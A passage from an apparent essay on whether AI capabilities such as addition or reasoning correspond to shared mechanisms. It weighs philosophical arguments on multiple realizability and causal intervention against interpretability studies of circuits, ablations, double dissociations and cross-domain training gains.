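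Fodor (1974) extended the argument to the sciences. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) cites his example of monetary exchange, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Physics has no single category for these events, but economics can still have laws about them. Likewise, a realist about AI could say that two models can both add even if their circuits have nothing in common, because something in each model plays the same role.

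Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that a mental state might have many mechanisms, but argued that findings about it would not generalize between unrelated ones. He compared such a state to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If people examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned that every piece was jadeite, they would have strong evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. Kim thinks the same holds for pain. If it had unrelated mechanisms in humans and Martians, evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would be no reason to expect the same of Martians. Psychology would then break up into a separate theory for each kind of creature. By the same reasoning, if Fable and Astra write code by unrelated mechanisms, a study of Fable's mistakes is a poor guide to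 Astra's.

Developers train every AI model to give correct answers, whereas nobody selected jade for being green. Different mechanisms can therefore support the same generalisations about success, at least on tasks like those in training. Kim's argument is more worrying for failures and unusual tasks, because training did not make the models alike in those cases.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, question whether different mechanisms produce the same mental state. They think philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brains. Hunger in humans and octopuses counts as one state only if we ignore what they eat and how they look for it. If we describe their brains in as little detail, those may count as alike too. Neuroscientists already compare brains this way. Korbinian Brodmann, for example, used 55 species to map the areas of the cortex. Bechtel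 and Mundale add that whether two things are the same depends on why we are comparing them. An engineer who wants to edit a model's circuit needs to know its exact components, while someone forecasting the model's mistakes may only need to know the steps it follows.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so with twelve hours, 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks can learn to do it perfectly, and researchers had found some that used a "clock" algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks and found that many used a different algorithm.

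The clock algorithm adds angles on a circle, much as some language models seem to do for ordinary addition. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum, 420°, is a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the numbers' coordinates on the circle.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point is in the direction of 210° from the centre. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is at 30°. These directions are opposite, so both points are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. To find the right line, the network needs absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions, but not multiplication.

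Unlike the clock algorithm, this method has a weakness with some pairs of numbers. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line and can't identify the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel. Copies that arrange the numbers differently around the circle can help with such pairs. Which algorithm a network learns depends on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input.

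If adding were identical to the clock algorithm, pizza networks could not add, even though they get the sums right. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that both kinds of network follow one more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows it to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second to 3, 7 or 11, so the number is 7.

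The networks narrow down the answer in a similar way, using sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons follows a wave that repeats 15 times across the numbers, so a neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers about four away. Groups with other spacings favour other sets, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in a clock network.

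This fits Bechtel and Mundale's view, since there are two algorithms on a fine description and one on a coarser description. But a description can be so permissive that it fits anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on how the algorithm's steps may correspond to the network's activations. A claim that two networks share an algorithm is therefore informative only if the correspondence is reasonably simple. The correspondence for modular addition seems simple enough, because the pizza neurons look almost identical to simpler ones once the researchers relabel the numbers. However, the coarser description leaves out the trouble with opposite numbers, which somebody predicting the network's errors would want to know about.

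### Equal scores in different model families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One task was to complete sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. All three models were right 99.6% of the time.

Xu looked for the responsible attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to the starting year, and replaced their output with its average. Xu also studied a naming task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy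 changed after Xu switched off various heads.

| Task and heads switched off | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year: five heads that attend to the starting year | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Later year: heads that attend to the preceding token | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Naming: heads that attend to the preceding token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Naming: five heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
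| Naming: five heads that attend to the other name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Xu also tested how the models continue sequences such as the days of the week and recall who lives in which city. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree.

This is good evidence that a circuit found in one model may be a poor guide to another model with the same score, but weaker evidence that the models follow different algorithms. Switching off the five heads in OLMo hardly changed its answers, but reduced its preference for later years over earlier ones by about 40%. So those heads contribute in OLMo too, although other components are enough to keep the answers right without them.

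Two models can also have the same circuit in one respect and not in another, even if they differ only in their random starting point. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits can correspond: what they do, where they are in the network, when they appear in training, how they interact with other components, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads developed at about the same stage of training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network were less consistent.

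### Two circuits in one network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical possibility, in which a single system produces the same mental state in different ways at different times. If that were common in AI, one couldn't equate a capability with a single mechanism, even within one model.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several circuits for the naming task in GPT-2, which has about 32,500 connections between its components. Their algorithm found a small set of connections with which the model still preferred "Mary" to "John" when all the others were set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

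The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was right on every example. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that were in at least one of them (4.1%). Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections were in every circuit, although the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%. Chen and colleagues got similar results on other tasks, and concluded that a model generally has many mechanisms for the same task. They think the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup components that take over after damage.

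They also explain this mathematically. A network this size has an enormous number of subsets of connections. If the connections' contributions roughly add up, some subsets that barely overlap will produce nearly the same total. Small differences between the totals don't matter as long as "Mary" still scores higher than "John".

But the 4.1% figure may understate how much the circuits have in common. The 11 connections found in all 20 circuits were enough on their own for more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Three connections were enough for 86.7%. A few shared connections therefore account for much of the accuracy, and many of the thousand or so others in each circuit may matter little. Chen and colleagues reply that no single connection is essential, since removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But with all three removed, they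 could find accurate circuits only after dividing the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

How similar the circuits are also depends on the standard of success. Chen and colleagues used another search method to find circuits that either chose the right name or reproduced the full network's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair shared 6% of their connections under the first standard and 34% under the second. Results for the naming task also seem to depend on the test sentences or the setup. The unmodified GPT-2 was always right in Chen and colleagues' tests, but Xu found that it preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts.

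### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different task, although Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. A model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten others, and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They searched for circuits three times with each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

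The circuits looked different. In the largest model, circuits for different sets of words shared an average of 37% of their connections. But repeated searches with words from the same set did not do much better, at 39%. Circuits for rare words were also slightly larger in all but the smallest model. One might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, so the researchers tested this in several ways:

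- They started with the connections that appeared for all five sets of words and added those found for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that set and by 73 on the others. The added connections were therefore useful for copying in general.
- They kept only the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets. In all but the smallest model, these made up at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the connections common to all five sets and the full circuits.
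- They took activations from a sequence of words in one band and inserted them into a run on words from another. In all but the smallest model, the output was the word from the first sequence at least 94% of the time.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and give a memorised answer after another, and confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. The tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in function.

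The evidence that the models use one mechanism for copying is strong, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. They acknowledge that their tests could miss small differences, or specialisation at a finer level than connections between components.

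### Why the conclusions differ

Chen and colleagues decide whether two mechanisms are the same mainly by counting shared connections, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether the circuits do the same thing. These criteria can give different results. If a model has more interchangeable components than a task requires, two circuits may share no connections and still perform the task in the same way.

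The searches also had different aims. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits and, in their main experiments, required a circuit only to choose correctly between two names. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not penalise overlap, and their search removed a connection only if doing so hardly changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. These differences would lead Chen and colleagues to find more varied circuits even if the two tasks were equally uniform.

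The results are therefore compatible. GPT-2 has many small sets of connections that can do the naming task, but it is unclear whether they carry out different computations. To find out, researchers could insert activations from one of Chen and colleagues' circuits into another and see whether the output changes as expected. They could also check whether the circuits make the same mistakes on harder sentences.

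Some tasks seem to involve more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks by changing their wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant, 86 had only one circuit that did, and 7 had none. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

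All nine pairs of variants of a repeated-sequence task worked in both directions. This task is much like Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, so the single mechanism they found may not extend to less uniform tasks.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit using a mixture of sums and questions about boxes. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on sums and 70% on boxes, although circuits found for either task alone did badly on the other. The number of circuits researchers find is therefore not a reliable count of the mechanisms behind a capability.

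### Whether equal scores mean similar failures

Realists who identify a capability with one particular mechanism have a serious problem. Clock and pizza networks add in different ways whenever they are described in enough detail to explain their errors, and a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another version in the same model. Realists can instead identify the capability with a functional role, as Putnam did with pain. On this view, a model can do the naming task if something in it takes the two names as input and causes the model to output the right one. Interventions show that networks contain such causes, even if different models use different attention heads.

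This version of realism risks being trivial. If "able to add" just means "contains something that produces correct sums", then saying that a model gives correct sums because it is able to add explains nothing. The role has to include more than the test results, for example that the same process works for new numbers and is used in calendar questions. Researchers can discover whether a model meets these further conditions.

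We can also infer less about failures than about successes from the functional role. Two models can fill the same role equally well on a benchmark and have different weaknesses, as Xu's three models did when they lost five heads. Differences in mechanism can be useful, because one model may catch another's mistakes. But because of these differences, testers can't infer from one model whether another with the same score has a particular weakness. Models with different mechanisms might still make the same mistake because their developers trained them on the same misleading text.

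It is better to compare the models' answers question by question. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be wrong on about 1% of questions if their errors are unrelated, and on 10% if their errors are identical. Overall agreement is easier to misread. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. But two circuits with 88% accuracy, the average in the largest model, would agree in this way on 79% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so these figures don't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. A useful comparison would also need to include several versions of each task, since two models that agree about the first object in a list may not agree about the eighth.

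## What removing parts of a model shows

Comparing two models' answers question by question can show that they fail on the same questions, but not what inside them causes the failures. To find the cause, researchers change part of a model and see which scores change. The philosopher James Woodward has given the best-known account of what such experiments establish. On his criterion, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y solely through its effect on X. To test whether a barometer's needle causes storms, for example, an experimenter should set the needle independently of the air pressure, perhaps with a randomising device, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests.

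### Intervening on "reasoning"

Researchers can set a neuron's activation to zero, but they can't switch off reasoning directly. Suppose silencing a thousand neurons lowers a model's score on logic puzzles. Those neurons might also help the model read the word "not" or put its answer in the required format, and losing either ability would lower the score too. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed".

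Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on the mind are usually "fat-handed", meaning that they change variables other than the target, and "soft", meaning that they shift a variable without fixing its value. Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold other factors fixed only across groups of people, which tells them little about any individual. AI researchers can avoid this last problem by giving the same question to an intact model and a copy with parts removed.

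It is also unclear what would count as "less reasoning". Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention can help identify it. An engineer could make a model reason worse by weakening its planning or its checking, and these two changes might lower different scores. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, is more optimistic and thinks that psychologists already explain behaviour by saying how it would differ if an intervention altered a mental state. But many of Rescorla's examples come from research on perception, where theories specify the mental states in detail, and nobody has an equally detailed theory of reasoning in language models.

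A convincing intervention on reasoning would lower scores on reasoning tasks in many formats without lowering scores on tasks that have the same wording but need no reasoning. For example, a model that can no longer work out the conclusion of a syllogism should still be able to copy the conclusion when it is given in the prompt.

### Double dissociation

A stroke is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it affects many parts of the brain at once, so neuropsychologists have long had to work out what they can infer from such damage. If an injury impairs one task and spares another, the two tasks may still use the same part. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that stops someone running but not walking, because walking also uses the knee but demands less of it.

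A double dissociation, in which damage A harms task 1 but spares task 2 and damage B does the reverse, is harder to explain in this way. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading problems. KT could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. If made-up words were just harder, KT should have struggled with them too. Many psychologists concluded that people have one system for recognising known words and another for applying spelling rules.

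### Four domains in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains taken from research on the human brain. The language tasks include making a verb agree with its subject, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. The physical reasoning tasks include judging whether an object will float, and the social reasoning tasks include judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

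For each task, they used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They kept the pairs that the model got right and gave each neuron a score of

(z − z′) × g

where z is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, z′ is its activation on the alternative, and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer rises with the neuron's activation. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a g of 0.2 scores 0.4. This estimates how far the preference would fall if the neuron behaved as it does on the alternative prompt. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Of all the neurons selected for either of two tasks, an average of 12.9% were selected for both if the tasks were in the same domain, and 3.0% if they were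 not.

Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another. For example, they could run the model on "86 + 15 =" but give the neurons selected for syllogisms the activations they have for "86 + 16 =". If the model failed to answer 101, those neurons also carried information about sums. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
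|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain task pairs, so the overall average mostly reflects that domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

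Language and reasoning show a clear double dissociation, because ablating neurons from the three reasoning domains lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. In a single-question demonstration, the team asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons silenced, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, whereas silencing its physical reasoning neurons left its English correct but its conclusions wrong.

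The results count against the view that "reasoning" names a single cause. If one mechanism handled equations, floating objects and hurt feelings, the neurons that matter most for one should also matter for the others, and mostly they did not. However, Han and colleagues examined only neurons in the feed-forward layers, and scored them at the last token before the answer. They could have missed a shared mechanism in the attention heads or one that acts earlier in the prompt. The separation was also weaker when they ablated more neurons. When they ablated the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, the loss on other domains rose from about 2 points to 17, while the loss within a domain rose from 18 to 43. The domains therefore seem to share many of the less important neurons.

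The size of the losses depends heavily on the kind of ablation. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the ablated neurons activations that favour a wrong answer. When they instead gave each of these neurons in Qwen2.5-32B its average activation, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still at least three times as large within a domain as outside it. The neurons carry information about the answer, but the model can do most of these tasks without it.

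### Other ways of dividing the tasks

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also found language and arithmetic largely separate, in five smaller models. They tested whether the circuit for one task was enough to do another when the rest of the network received misleading activations. The circuits for solving "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit for spelling out such an expression without solving it was different. Finding the first operation in a sum and finding the most closely connected words in a sentence have a similar structure, but neither task's circuit was enough to do the other task. Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with little overlap may still depend on each other, because a few shared connections can contribute much of their performance.

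In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They selected neurons much more active on one kind of text than on others. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most specific to English, code, Spanish or Chinese badly damaged the model's predictions of that kind of text and hardly affected its predictions of the rest. Zeroing the code neurons also lowered scores on mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. This agrees with Han and colleagues, who put code and mathematics in the same domain. But the effect was not always specific to code, since zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered one model's mathematics score by 10 points.

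School subjects were much harder to separate. A simple classifier could identify from the activations which of four groups of subjects a question belonged to, with over 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons was strongly selective for one group. In every model, removing a subject's neurons damaged performance on that subject at least one and a half times as much as on the others, on average, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far in calling the damage "flat". They put this ratio at no more than 2.4, but the averages they report imply at least 3.9 in one model.

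They suggest that neurons specialise only where parts of the training text use different vocabulary and symbols. Chinese and code look very different from English prose, but questions about biology and physics look much alike. Han and colleagues' results on physical reasoning count against this, because their physical and social tasks are both in everyday English. But the teams used models of very different sizes and selected neurons differently, one by activity and the other by estimated effect on the answer. Applying Han and colleagues' method to school subjects in both sets of models would help show which difference matters.

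Arithmetic and logic, which Han and colleagues treat as one domain, came apart in another experiment. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for combinations of weights that have little effect on a model's average error when they change. A combination that matters for only a few memorised passages should be of this kind. They removed such combinations from three layers of OLMo-2 7B and compared its scores with those of the original:

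| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. A mathematics score can therefore fall even though the model can still work out which sum to do.

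In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the most important layers lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%, while the largest losses in factual recall were 10–30%. They conclude that mathematics requires specialised layers, but the example of the knee suggests another explanation. If the damage makes a model go wrong at one step in ten, its accuracy falls to 90% on one-step questions and to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, on ten-step questions. Damage to a mechanism that both tasks share could therefore produce much the same pattern.

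Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Nepal and colleagues found damage with the opposite effect, so both report single dissociations. Nick Chater points out that a single dissociation in patients can still be a problem for some theories of reading. Likewise, Merullo and colleagues' result is a problem for the theory that arithmetic and logic depend equally on the same weights.

### Double dissociations without modules

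In 1995 David Plaut showed that even a double dissociation doesn't require separate modules. He trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning and then removed connections at random. Damage to connections near the spelling end mostly harmed abstract words such as "plea", and damage to connections among the units for meaning mostly harmed concrete words such as "bed". But damage in either place could produce either result. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the connections among the meaning units. Both kinds of word used the whole network, but to different degrees.

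Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. After random damage to the connections between spelling and meaning, some patients were worse at abstract words and others at concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes similar results in another network to ordinary variation. With enough random injuries, a few will by chance impair one category much more than the other.

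Bullinaria thinks such findings are less of a problem than they look. In a very small network, a single unit can act as a module. Two tasks can also depend on one shared resource in different ways, so that mild damage harms one more and severe damage harms the other more. Earlier work by Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a network with no modules produces only single dissociations, once artefacts of small networks are excluded. Bullinaria now allows an exception for common irregular words and rare regular ones.

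To meet these objections, researchers should use large networks, compare averages over many ablations, vary the amount of damage, and include many random sets of neurons of the same size. Han and colleagues did most of this. They averaged over 2,070 combinations of tasks, and the losses were larger within domains than across them at all four amounts of damage. Armstrong and colleagues used only one random set per model and 150 mathematics problems. In one model, removing random neurons appeared to raise accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. A fall of 16 points is probably too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

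Realism about a capability doesn't require a module dedicated to it. By Woodward's criterion, a set of neurons can help cause correct answers in arithmetic even if it also does other work. Plaut's network shows only that we can't infer two separate causes from two patterns of damage.

### When other parts take over

Ablation can also miss causes. If another component takes over when one is removed, the model's behavior may not change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed component did nothing. The attention heads that Xu switched off in OLMo are a partial example, since the model's answers hardly changed but its preference for the right ones weakened. Bullinaria recommends checking whether relearning after damage has changed the pattern of deficits. A finished language model doesn't relearn without further training, but its later layers can respond to damage while processing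 a single prompt.

Researchers can keep other components from compensating for an ablated one by holding them at their activations from the undamaged run, or by ablating the suspected backup at the same time. If removing either component alone doesn't lower the model's score but removing both lowers it by 30 points, each can make up for the loss of the other. Researchers should also measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Han and colleagues' main ablation results count only whether answers were right, so the small losses outside each domain don't rule out neurons that contribute to several domains but have backups.

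### Categories built into the test

*Commentary on Thomas* objects that double dissociations rely on "experimenter-defined categories". If researchers select neurons using tasks they have labelled "social reasoning", then test those neurons on other tasks with that label, they may find neurons for whatever the tasks have in common, such as words for feelings. Seven of Han and colleagues' nine physical reasoning tasks, for example, share a prompt template.

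Han and colleagues selected neurons separately for each task, then used an algorithm to group the tasks by the neurons they shared. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. The researchers also tested GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone probably don't explain why the earlier grouping separated them.

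These controls don't address the choice of tasks. None of the 46 tasks tests recall of facts such as dates or capital cities. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic might have been grouped with factual recall instead of logic if such tasks had been included. They chose which weights to remove without using categories such as arithmetic or logic, although they used memorised text to decide which layers to edit.

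In a stronger test, one team would group a large and varied collection of unlabelled tasks by the neurons they depend on. A second team would then write new tasks in different formats, and the first team would predict which of these each ablation should harm. If the groups predicted the harm better than labels such as "formal reasoning" did, that would be a good reason to replace the labels.

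## What training on one skill does to others

Like ablation, training is an intervention, but it usually raises scores instead of lowering them. If "better at reasoning" means that one underlying capability has grown, training on one kind of reasoning should also improve the other kinds by predictable amounts.

### The proportional-gain test

Suppose training raises θ, the latent variable in the one-factor model, by Δθ and leaves the loadings and remainders as they were. The gain on test j is then

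Δx_j = λ_j Δθ

Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.8 and a logic test has a loading of 0.6, with scores measured in standard deviations across models. If training raises the mathematics score by 0.8 by raising the shared capability θ, then θ rose by 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the logic score should rise by 0.6. If the logic score doesn't move, either no single capability causes both scores, or the training taught something specific to the mathematics test and raised that test's remainder instead of θ.

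In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) proved that if a treatment can affect a set of tests only through one latent variable, the gain on each test divided by that test's loading on the variable must be the same. They applied the same reasoning to data linking a life satisfaction questionnaire to later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single latent cause.

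The theorem also implies that the ratio between the gains on two tests must be the same whatever the training was, which researchers can check without knowing the loadings. In the example, the logic gain should always be 0.75 times the mathematics gain, whether the model trained on algebra, law or chess.

A fair comparison leaves out the test that most resembles the training data, because practice nearly always teaches something specific to that test. The comparison also needs a suitable scale, since a model that already scores 98% can gain only two percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the log-odds of the expected score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in proportion to capability.

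Passing the test would not prove that a single capability exists. In the earlier example of five unrelated skills, training that added a randomly chosen missing skill would also raise all five scores equally on average. A failure is more informative, although training, like ablation, can change several things at once.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it made its own attempts, and training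 made the successful ones more likely.

| Score (%) | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
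| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods raised mathematics scores by similar amounts, but for each point gained, the code score rose by 0.42 points after reinforcement learning and fell by 0.35 points after supervised training. If both methods had worked only by raising one general capability, their effects on code should have been similar too, so at least one must have changed something besides that capability.

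Some of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. ACPBench consists of yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing. The model probably often failed to answer in a form that the grader could read, and mathematics training fixed that. On HaluEval, training seems to have caused the same formatting problem, and the score fell to 2.3%.

The researchers' Transferability Index divides a model's average relative gain in other domains by its relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading. A third version of the model, trained to imitate shorter solutions, scored 741% on the index for other reasoning, compared with 80% for the reinforcement-trained model. Its score was so high because it had improved much less in mathematics and its planning score had risen more than sixfold.

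The form of the solutions also matters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained Mistral-7B on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversations. It scored 72.4% on school arithmetic, compared with 40.7% for a version trained on conversations alone, but it scored lower than that version on six of eight general reasoning tests. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, improved by about 10% in relative terms on science questions and 12% on logic questions. It also wrote longer answers in other subjects. LIMO may therefore have carried over a habit of working at length, which is useful in many subjects, rather than mathematical skill.

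### Training on one domain at a time

The version of the test that needs no loadings requires gains from several kinds of training. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
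|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

All sixteen gains are positive, as expected if the four domains have something in common. Logic training raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, whereas mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9.0. This asymmetry is compatible with one common cause, because the mathematics test could have a higher loading or logic training could have raised θ more.

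The ratios are harder to reconcile with a single cause. Science and puzzle training both left out mathematics and logic, so we can compare their effects on those two tests. In log-odds, the logic gain was 0.23 times the mathematics gain after science training and 0.90 times after puzzle training. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is large. The training puzzles were mostly exercises in logic, so a narrower capability shared by logic and puzzles might explain the difference. But then logic training should have helped with puzzles more than mathematics training did, and the results don't show this.

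The order of training also mattered. Mathematics training alone raised the science score by 9.0 points, but when it followed science training, the science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When mathematics came first, the science score reached 40.8%. If mathematics training only raised a capability that is also used to answer science questions, it should not have lowered the science score in either order.

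Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics improves readily because the base model had already seen so much of it. The answer format is probably another reason. On GPQA, their four-option science test, guessing would be expected to score 25%, but the untrained models scored 8–11% and the one trained on mathematics scored 19.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that better formatting accounted for much more of the improvement than better reasoning did, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. Better formatting could therefore explain part of the gain in every domain.

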